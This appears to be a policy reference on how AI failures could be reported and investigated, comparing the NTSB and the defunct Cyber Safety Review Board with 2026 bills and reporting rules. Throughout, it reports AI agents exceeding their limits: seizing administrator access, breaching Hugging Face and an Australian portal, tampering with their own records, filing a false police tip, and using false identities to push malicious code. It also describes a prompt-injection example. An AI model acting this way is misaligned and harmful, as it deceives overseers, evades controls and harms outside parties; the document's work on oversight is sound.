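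A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the law to require more if companies wouldn't offer it. The criticism is fair about the redactions and the scope but less fair about the data, since OpenAI twice widened access when the researchers found gaps.

Anthropic has agreed to a METR review of the cases it disclosed in July. Members of Congress have also been asking questions by letter, with mixed results. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter asking again whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in the tests before 23 July, because Anthropic's first reply hadn't answered the question.

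### Who must report what

Reporting duties for AI incidents are new and vary by place. At a May 2026 workshop, NIST, the federal standards agency, distinguished incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about an event that meets a set definition, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments so that they can learn from each other (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)).

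| Rule | Who reports | To whom | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | A new state office | 72 hours after establishing that an incident occurred | Civil penalties |
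| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines under the Act |
| White House Super Intelligence Force's demand of 9 October 2026 | AI companies | Those affected and the government | Immediately | None stated |
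| Federal practices of 16 October 2026 | Developers that choose to follow them | NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Voluntary | None |

**California's law** has been in force since January 2026, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

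The visa forms and the false tip clearly fall outside this definition. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, but agents tried to falsify their own records, so it might fit the fourth kind. OpenAI could argue that the attempts were too crude to raise the risk of catastrophe. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so the public may not learn whether a developer has filed one.

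The EU's code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that would fit the Hugging Face case better than California's categories do. It is less clear how the duty applies to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, because the EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market.

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in early October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On the day Anthropic told it about the October cases, the Force demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately, put right any harm and prevent a repeat, and called this "not optional". It also said it wouldn't tolerate late reports, according to TVN24, citing Axios. In its statement, the Force didn't say how it would enforce any of this. At its first formal meeting the following week, it put Emil Michael,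 a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report to the federal government.

A requirement to report "immediately" is stricter than any of the laws in the table, but it doesn't specify when the clock starts. In Philadelphia, a company that phoned within an hour of finding the tip would still have been ten weeks late.

### The federal practices of October 2026

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA released on 16 October is called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The NSA's publications list showed no revised edition in early December.

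According to Hoefer, the practices define a **control incident** as an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, breaking the rules or safeguards meant to limit its task or keep humans in charge. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker steers the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, the event isn't primarily a control incident. A **near miss** is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one.

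Under this definition, OpenAI had a control incident before July, because agents gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June. It would have counted even though no outsider was affected. If staff had used the definition on 27 June, they would have found it harder to treat the alert as a routine side effect of the test.

In the Philadelphia case, the model submitted a tip nobody wanted, but Anthropic's instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, so it is hard to say which control the model compromised. A company could record the tip as a near miss or leave it out. The visa forms fit the definition better if, as Hoefer believes, the model had instructions to stay on a practice site.

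The practices also advise companies to:

- preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did
- keep logs that are hard to tamper with
- analyze the root cause and write a report afterwards
- strengthen controls before restarting the system

The July events show why the last step depends on the others. OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage on 5 July and added controls before it restarted its tests two days later. But it hadn't yet worked out what the agents were doing, so the controls dealt with the wrong problem.

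The practices are voluntary, and they cover training and evaluation, so they don't deal directly with an agent that fails while working for a customer. The developer, the customer and perhaps a cloud company could each hold part of the record of such a failure, and it may be unclear who should report it.

Another difficulty Hoefer raises is that a candid incident report also helps anyone who wants to sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", but the plaintiff's lawyers can read in the 37-page technical report it published when its staff saw the warnings and that they let the test continue.

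## What investigation boards have been tried or proposed for cyber and AI incidents?

The US government has tried once to copy the NTSB for computer security. In late 2020, officials learned that Russian hackers had got into federal agencies through a SolarWinds software update. In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order that called for a review board modelled on the NTSB, an idea Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had been advocating, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in February 2022. The board published three reports before the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

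The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the idea. Members of Congress introduced a bill for a new board in September and another in November, and the September bill is much closer to the NTSB's design.

### How the Cyber Safety Review Board worked

The CSRB started with 15 members, some from agencies such as the Defense Department, the FBI and the NSA, and others from companies such as Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. All of them served part-time and kept their "day jobs", as DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) pointed out. Rob Silvers, a senior DHS official, chaired the board. CISA, the DHS agency that helps defend federal networks, funded it and supplied its support staff.

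Under the executive order, the board could begin a review when the government set up a special group of agencies to handle a major incident, when the President asked for one through the national security adviser, or when the Secretary of Homeland Security thought one was necessary. The order also required the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, but it never reviewed that case. The Department of Homeland Security was one of the agencies the hackers had got into, so a review would have covered the department's own defences.

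The board's first review dealt with Log4j instead, and two more followed:

- **Log4j (July 2022).** Log4j is a free piece of software that a huge number of programs use to keep records of their activity. Researchers disclosed a serious flaw in it in December 2021. The board warned that vulnerable copies would stay in use for a decade or longer.
- **Lapsus$ (August 2023).** Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who got into large companies with simple tricks such as taking over an employee's phone number. The board urged companies to stop relying on login codes that arrive by text message.
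- **Microsoft Exchange Online (April 2024).** Hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary's. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and blamed a series of avoidable errors and a poor security culture.

Only the Microsoft review looks much like an NTSB investigation. It traced one event from the stolen key back to the company's management, as the NTSB traced the Tempe crash back to Uber's safety culture. The other two reviews were closer to the safety studies the NTSB carries out alongside its investigations.

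### Did its design hold it back?

DHS itself thought the board needed more power. Its draft, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have written the board into law but kept it inside the department. According to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*, Silvers wanted Congress to authorise the board's funding and let it issue subpoenas. He expected it to need them only rarely, and compared the power with the NTSB's. Congress did not pass the bill.

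Outside experts wanted larger changes. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Tarah Wheeler, who runs the cybersecurity firm Red Queen Dynamics, said board members "don't have the time, freedom or authority" to investigate thoroughly. She wanted an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators, Federal News Network reported.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supported subpoenas because companies can sometimes protect their profits by withholding information. Another witness, John Miller, who represented a technology trade association, disagreed with him on this, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper also thought conflicts of interest would be hard to remove, since cybersecurity experts move between government and industry and the leading firms have government clients.

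The board's lack of subpoena power doesn't seem to have hurt its Microsoft review much. Microsoft cooperated, and the report was still harsh. The report's main gap was how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft said it didn't know, and a subpoena can't produce information a company doesn't have. But Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate, since it sells a great deal of software to the government. A smaller or more hostile company might have refused, and the board couldn't have compelled it.

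The shortage of full-time staff probably limited how many cases the board could take. The Microsoft review took less than eight months, which is quick by the NTSB's standards. But the board finished only three reviews in its three years, far fewer than the number of investigations the NTSB's small highway office launches in a single year.

The CSRB's conflicts of interest were worse than those in the NTSB's party system, which keeps companies out of the analysis. Technology executives on the CSRB could help decide what had gone wrong at a competitor or a customer unless they stepped aside. DFRLab suggested mixing full-time and part-time members, with a public process for handling conflicts, so the board would keep its current knowledge of the industry.

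The board ended because its legal status was weak. It existed under an executive order, inside a department whose head chose its members, so the department could dismiss them all at once. In January 2025, the acting secretary ended every membership on DHS's advisory committees and said this would stop the misuse of resources. This also stopped the CSRB's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. Four Democratic senators, including Warner, later asked DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

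The White House has also removed members of the NTSB, but career staff kept working on its open cases. The CSRB had no investigators of its own who could have finished the Salt Typhoon review.

The board may also have had too little time to develop. Herr (2024) told senators that it was not yet in its final form, and pointed out that the first body to investigate civil aviation accidents dates from the 1920s, while the NTSB didn't take its present form until the 1970s. That is a fair defence of the board's early weaknesses, although the NTSB's forerunners were at least backed by legislation.

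### Senator Markey's bill

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. The day before his office announced the bill, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government's social services agency. The breach happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell his government until 10 September, in an email to a general inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

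Markey argues that the board is needed because companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures, so the public learns important details "piecemeal". The delays in the Australian case support this argument, as do the terms of the METR and Redwood review, which OpenAI could limit because the researchers were there by agreement.

The board's membership rules closely follow the NTSB's. The President would appoint five members with the Senate's consent for five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. Its technical staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. The board could issue subpoenas and would work separately from regulators and enforcement agencies. Johnson reported that it would also coordinate with the secretary of commerce. Its independence might depend on what that coordination involves in practice.

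The board would investigate major incidents that affect federal civilian computer systems, or other systems if they support critical infrastructure. It would also examine industry-wide weaknesses and failures by regulators, as the NTSB does when it names the FAA as a contributor to an accident.

Markey also wants the board to examine near misses. ExecutiveGov described a voluntary, anonymised system through which organisations and individuals could report events that might have disrupted critical communications or exposed sensitive information. Aviation's closest equivalent is NASA's confidential reporting scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers. An engineer at an AI company could use Markey's system to report that an agent had escaped its test environment and done no damage. But an anonymous report may leave out details investigators need to find the logs.

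The bill would leave out some of the year's cases. For the attack on Hugging Face, someone would have to decide whether the company counts as critical infrastructure. Anthropic's agents submitted visa forms to a federal website, but through a public form, so the State Department might not call that a cybersecurity incident. The false murder tip in Philadelphia looks even less like one. A board for cyberattacks by AI agents would therefore have no clear role when an agent does harm without hacking anything.

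### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the root causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The board could not regulate or enforce rules.

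The bill, called the ROOT CAUSE Act, came out on the same day as three other Republican bills on AI and cybersecurity. Its scope includes attacks linked to AI or to cyber terrorism, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Luttrell presented it mainly as a defence measure, calling cyber "the next phase in the evolution of warfare". The Hugging Face case involved no foreign adversary, and the most useful evidence was about how an American company ran its tests. Luttrell's board could investigate a case like that, but he seems to have had a different kind of attacker in mind.

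The bill would require the board to publish its criteria for choosing incidents, and a majority of its members would have to vote for an investigation before it could open. The published criteria would improve on the NTSB model, since the NTSB had no written criteria for some modes of transportation until GAO pressed it to adopt them. The vote is harder to defend because it would take longer than the NTSB's conference calls, and members who want to avoid an embarrassing case could vote against it.

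**Location.** CISA helps federal agencies protect their networks, and one of the other Republican bills would have it help secure their AI agents too. A board inside CISA that investigated an intrusion at a federal agency might therefore have to criticise CISA, the kind of conflict that led Congress to make the NTSB independent. DFRLab, however, thought the CSRB had benefited from being in DHS and should stay there in the near term, while lawmakers considered how it might later become independent. A new board would get offices, lawyers and a budget faster inside an existing agency, but whatever happened to that agency would also affect the board.

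Press accounts differ on whether the board's findings could expose anyone to liability. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. That limits only what the board writes, so a plaintiff's lawyer might still use the report in court. ExecutiveGov reported that nobody would face liability on the basis of the board's findings. This broader protection is closer to the law that keeps NTSB reports out of suits for damages, and would do more to encourage engineers to talk.

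### The AI Safety Board bill

Opponents in the Senate blocked a third proposal, for an AI Safety Board, in September. The proposal's main purpose is to give the government access to models before companies release them, and it has little to do with investigation. That makes it more like the FAA's approval of a new aircraft design than the NTSB's work after a crash.

Access before release could still help an investigator, because someone outside the company would already know the model and might have test results to compare with its later behaviour. But it would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

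Warner's earlier proposal, from July, would have given the commerce secretary 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). That board would not have been an investigative body either. The secretary and the heads of NIST and CISA would each have picked at least one member. The board could have advised on risks, but its members would have been chosen by agencies whose own work might need examining.

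### How the designs compare

The table leaves out the AI Safety Board and Warner's risk board because neither is mainly an investigator. A dash marks a point that press accounts of the bill don't cover.

| | NTSB | CSRB, 2022–2025 | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate agency since 1975 | Inside DHS, under an executive order | Independent, but coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
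| Trigger | Every civil aviation accident, and cases it must or may take in other modes | A major-incident group, the President or the DHS secretary | Major incidents on federal or other important systems, and near misses | Major cyber incidents that fit published criteria |
| Who votes | Staff decide on launches, and members vote on the largest reports | Members approved reports | Five members confirmed by the Senate | Members, with a majority needed to launch |
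| Full-time investigators | Yes | No | Technical staff | – |
| Subpoena | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Company experts | Help with the facts and stay out of the analysis | Sat on the board | – | – |
| Protection from liability | Law keeps reports out of suits for damages | No law | Board assigns no fault or liability | Board assigns no liability, and possibly more |
| Publication | Public reports | Public reports | Public findings and recommendations | Protection for sensitive material, and regular oversight by Congress |

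Markey's bill copies the NTSB's top level almost exactly. It is less clear whether it would also copy how the NTSB runs cases, with a career investigator-in-charge leading each one and companies' engineers working under supervision. Neither bill seems to require developers to report incidents the way aircraft operators must report accidents, and Markey's system for near misses is voluntary. A board might therefore learn of an incident only when the developer chose to announce it, and its investigators would then start as late as everyone else did in 2026.

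### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about new AI laws is that they would duplicate existing ones. At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress wrote new ones. He also doubted the value of a rule that takes two or three years to develop, because the technology would have changed by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, urged Congress to use the laws it has and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue deceptive practices (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

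Existing law has at least one large gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires that someone intended to get into a computer without permission, but in many of the 2026 cases no human asked the agent to do so. Even a successful prosecution or FTC case would serve a different purpose from a board's investigation, since a company can settle without anyone publishing why its agent behaved as it did.

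Chilson's own account of the incidents is a good argument for a board. He said they trace back to the people who designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and he concluded that the law should require reasonable care. But someone first has to find out what those people did and knew, and the developers have controlled most of that information.

Burlison's worry about speed applies less to a board than to regulation, because a board doesn't need new rules for each new kind of model. A board would still have to work faster than the NTSB usually does, or its reports might describe systems nobody uses any more.

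Companies may fear that a public report will expose trade secrets or show attackers a weakness, while critics fear that a company could use the same argument to hide its mistakes. Markey would require public reports, and the ROOT CAUSE Act has rules to protect sensitive material. The NTSB both publishes reports and protects sensitive material, but much depends on who decides what is sensitive. OpenAI made that decision in the METR and Redwood review.

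The argument about subpoenas has also changed since 2024. Silvers wanted subpoena power so that the CSRB could compel hacking victims to speak honestly. Victims usually want to find out what happened, so Silvers could reasonably expect to use the power rarely. But when a developer's own agent does the damage, the developer holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose from disclosing it, so a board without subpoena power would be much weaker.

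The **cost** is mostly staff. House Democrats say the administration has fired, sidelined or pushed out nearly 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of the agency, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. That count is partisan, but Republicans seem to agree that CISA is short of the right people. One of the bills they introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would pilot a scheme to bring AI specialists into the agency from companies, universities and national laboratories. Luttrell argues that the threat makes action urgent, which is a reason to spend the money but doesn't show where the investigators would come from. An independent board like Markey's would have to recruit from the same small pool and pay for its own offices.

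The CSRB's history most strongly supports the objection about **politicisation**. Markey would address it with the NTSB's formula of fixed terms, Senate confirmation and a limit on members from one party. After the recent removals from the NTSB, that formula no longer guarantees much, but dismissing five Senate-confirmed members is still harder than ending advisory appointments. The ROOT CAUSE Act relies on published criteria and congressional oversight, which would make it more embarrassing for a board to avoid an obvious case but couldn't force it to take one.

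Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that focuses more on punishment than on explaining failures. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Murphy said heads of AI companies could face prison. A no-fault board could operate alongside such a law, just as the NTSB operates alongside lawsuits and prosecutions. But an engineer who feared a criminal charge would have a strong reason to say nothing to the board, even if the board stated that it assigns no blame.

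### Prospects from January 2027

Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the current session ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That helps Markey more than Luttrell, who decided not to run for re-election, so Torres or another member would have to take over the ROOT CAUSE Act.

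Even with a Democratic majority, Markey would need at least four Republican senators to create a board, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If he vetoed the bill, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. He might more easily accept a board with no power to regulate, and the ROOT CAUSE Act shows that at least one House Republican likes the idea.

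Boards also have to compete with other AI proposals, several of which have more momentum:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, which two Democrats and a Republican have outlined, would require companies to publish and follow safety plans, with civil penalties for violations.
- **The FRONTIER Act** began as a bipartisan bill. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it to expand the reporting of safety incidents, possibly without her Republican co-author.
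- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let DHS order a company to slow or shut down a system, and would require reports of incidents within 15 days. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, will join the House Democratic leadership in January.

A reporting law could supply the notifications that the board bills seem to lack, depending on which incidents it covers. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack started inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

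Congress will probably investigate on its own before it creates another body to do so. Democrats at the December hearing promised inquiries into AI companies, and Markey joked on election night that they would need to "plant new forests" for all their subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take some of their jurisdiction, and a new investigation board could cause a similar dispute.

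More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to call their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and report to Congress. The caucus could begin an assessment within hours, without a new law. But an informal group has no subpoena power or forensic staff, and its contacts may work for the company whose system failed.

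## Which NTSB practices would work for AI failures?

If Congress creates a board to investigate AI failures, the board will need rules for how its investigators learn of a failure, whom they send and who is in charge. The NTSB has developed its own rules over decades. Of the eight practices below, two would work for AI agents unchanged, five would need changes, and one is unsuitable.

### Compulsory notification: usable with changes

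An airline has to notify the NTSB even when a crew lands safely on a taxiway, whereas AI developers mostly have to report only serious harm. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also based mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

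GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The easiest way would be to copy the NTSB's list of named events, which tells an operator exactly when to report. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the federal practices of October 2026 already give some examples of control incidents, such as an agent operating physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders, exploiting a weakness that someone created by mistake, or making an unauthorised payment. A compulsory list could add an agent that gains administrator rights or tampers with its own activity log. An engineer could apply that list more easily than California's test, which may require a judgement about whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

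*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests reporting deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The NTSB instead requires operators to call immediately about any event on its list, with whatever they know, and then adjusts its own response to the severity. The NTSB's approach suits AI better because a developer often can't tell in the first hours how severe an incident is. A short call takes little time, and the written report can follow later.

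A strict reporting deadline does not make developers detect failures sooner. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to Philadelphia's police. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, says that OpenAI told Australia about its breach 84 days after it happened and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The rules would therefore need to require developers to check their records regularly as well as to report failures.

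Automated checks won't find everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A board should therefore also take calls from users and victims, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) envisages.

The aircraft's operator notifies the NTSB of an accident, and for AI the natural equivalent is whoever runs the agent. In a test, that is the developer. Once a business is using the agent, the business may see the damage while the developer has the logs, so both should have to report. Participants at NIST's May workshop also wanted contracts to specify suppliers' duties to notify each other, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

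Pilots worry about what the FAA does with their admissions, and AI developers have similar reasons not to report failures. India plans a national AI incident database in which a report carries no threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Starting with a small trial seems right, since nobody yet knows how much protection it takes to change a company's behaviour, and too much would leave victims without a remedy.

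### Launch criteria: usable with changes

The NTSB classifies an accident as major if it is a catastrophe, significantly affects public confidence or transportation safety, or involves an issue already under study. Only the phrase "transportation safety" would have to change for these criteria to cover AI failures.

This example applies the major-accident test to the incidents of 2026. The judgements are this reference's own, and no agency has made them. The example replaces "transportation safety" with the safety of the people and systems that an AI agent can reach, and it assumes at first that the board has no relevant study under way.

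The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models for the British government. In July, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary products.

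| Incident | Catastrophic? | Effect on public confidence or safety | Major? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents gain administrator access to an internal service, June | No | None at the time, because nobody outside knew | No |
| OpenAI's agents breach an Australian government portal, June | No | Strong, once the government found out | Yes |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July | No | Strong | Yes |
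| Unauthorised actions in the UK institute's tests, July | No | Slight | No |
| Anthropic's agents get into three organisations' systems, disclosed in July | No | Fairly strong | Probably |
| False tip to Philadelphia's police, July | No | Mostly local | No |
| Visa applications on a State Department website | No | Moderate, since it prompted a White House demand | Borderline |

No one died in any of these incidents, so the test's result for each one depends on public confidence, which depends on publicity. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify for a launch, but the event of 26 June, 15 days earlier, would not, even though a launch could have done the most good then. Investigators who arrived that week might have worked out what the agents' message board was for before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

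The test's other route, through an issue under study, would have the opposite problem of letting in too many incidents. If the board had been studying agents that leave their test environments, all seven incidents could have counted as major, including a form that a spam filter caught. The board would need something like the NTSB's investigation classes to sort them. The Hugging Face case would be Class 1, and the police tip could be a Class 4 case that one investigator handles from the office.

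Three questions would improve the test for AI:

- Did the agent gain access or abilities that its operator had tried to deny it?
- How many other agents run on the same model or the same faulty setup?
- Will important evidence disappear if nobody acts today?

An investigator could answer these questions before the press learns of the incident. Other fields already act before harm occurs. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international air accident rules, which call for investigating near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules that treat near misses as data for managing risk. California has not yet decided how to sort incident information. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the state's AI law, Singer and colleagues (2026) list this among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

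### Specialist groups: usable with changes

The NTSB's method of giving each subject to one specialist, who heads a working group, would carry over well. The subjects would have to change. The most useful guide to the new ones is Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, who adapted the methods that aviation and other industries use to trace human error. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three categories:

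- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the code that passes information between the model and its tools.
- **Contextual factors** are the conditions the agent met, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The label describes behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

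Suppose an AI agent reads a malicious email and sends a customer's data to a stranger. The attacker planted instructions in the email, the scaffolding failed to filter it, and the agent treated the instructions as a legitimate request. Each fault has a different remedy, and often a different organisation has to apply it.

These categories focus on the agent, so an investigation also needs people who examine the agent's supervisors. Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have records of who approved what, which safeguards existed and how staff were meant to escalate a problem. In the OpenAI case, these people would examine the on-call staff's advice on 27 June that the test could continue. The table matches eight aviation subjects with AI ones and shows the one that has no match.

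| Aviation specialty | AI specialty | What the specialist would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Activity logs | Time-stamped prompts, reasoning text, commands and tool responses |
| Operations | Task history | Who started the run, the instructions, the goal, and how similar runs went |
| Systems | Model and tool access | The exact model version, the scaffolding, and the agent's permissions and passwords |
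| Powerplants | Training | Training data, feedback, learning methods and recent changes to the model |
| Weather | Outside information | Web pages, emails and other agents' messages, including any hidden instructions |
| Air traffic control | Monitoring | Alerts, network controls, shutdown controls, and who could see or use them |
| Human performance | Operators and oversight staff | Workload, training, handovers and on-call decisions |
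| Survival factors | Containment and effects | Harm to outsiders, when they were told, and how staff stopped the agent |
| Structures | No counterpart | None, because a failed agent leaves no wreckage |

Without a structures specialist, investigators of AI failures would lose a source of physical evidence. The scars on the jet and the helicopter in the Potomac showed how the two had collided, independently of either aircraft's recorders. After an AI failure, nearly all the evidence consists of records that someone's software wrote. The closest equivalent to those scars is a trace on the victim's own systems, which the containment specialist would collect.

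The match between a powerplants specialist and a training specialist is also weak. A powerplants specialist can take an engine apart and see which blade broke, but a training specialist can list everything that went into a model and still not know which part of it produced a particular action.

### Duty rotation: usable as it is

An AI board could adopt the NTSB's roster almost unchanged, with specialists from each subject on call at all hours for a set period. They would rarely need to reach an airport within two hours, but they would urgently need to phone the developer, the victim and any cloud company and order them to preserve evidence before routine deletion or an emergency repair destroys it.

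A duty officer could not be expected to stop the agent. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants at NIST's workshop that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The NTSB doesn't control planes in flight, and the duty officer would likewise have to rely on the operator's own automatic controls to stop the agent.

An on-call roster for the eight AI specialties in the table above would need 8 × 4 = 32 specialists if four people in each took turns. Each specialist would be on call one week in four, or 13 weeks a year. Four investigators-in-charge on the same pattern would bring the total to 36, not counting managers, lawyers, press officers or writers. This calculation is also this reference's own.

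The roster would have eight specialists on duty at any time, enough for one full team. If a second major incident happened in the same week, the board would have to call in off-duty staff or send smaller teams.

Open cases would limit the number of launches more than on-call weeks would. Suppose each launch takes eight specialists three months of full-time work each, from the first call to the draft report. With 12 launches a year, each of the 32 specialists would work on three and spend nine months of the year on them. With 16 launches, they would have no time left for training or holidays.

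Sixteen is few compared with the roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that TechRadar counts in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. The writer, who sells security services and may be overcounting, thinks the real number is over 80. Even 30 full investigations would mean 240 assignments, or seven or eight for each specialist. A board this size would have to assign one person to most incidents, as the NTSB does with most private-plane crashes.

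The obvious sources for a 32-person roster are the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. The current headcount of either is hard to establish from public sources, but the roster would take about a third of the staff at an institute of 100, or 16% at one of 200. It would be almost as large as the NTSB's whole highway office, which had the equivalent of 33 full-time staff in 2025.

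The American institute was already short of people. CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a 2026 job notice that uses the institute's earlier name, cites a "severe shortage of candidates" as the reason for using special hiring powers. Moving a third of its staff to investigations would leave fewer people to test models before release, and that testing might prevent some of the failures.

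Money looks like a smaller obstacle. The NTSB's $145 million budget comes to about $350,000 for each of its 416 employees, including laboratories, travel and rent. At that rate, 32 specialists would cost about $11 million a year. The actual cost would probably be higher, because AI researchers can earn far more in industry than government pay scales allow.

Borrowing the institutes' staff would also create conflicts of interest. An institute that had tested a model and missed the danger would be investigating its own work. The UK institute, for example, could hardly be an independent investigator of the July tests in which agents targeted real projects, because it ran them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, argues that aviation's separation of operators, regulators and investigators is essential because, without it, operators tend to suppress incident reports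 or regulators tend to politicise them.

The American institute may be moving closer to politics. In October, the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. A board would do better to hire its own core staff and borrow from the institutes only for particular tests.

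### A single investigator-in-charge: usable as it is

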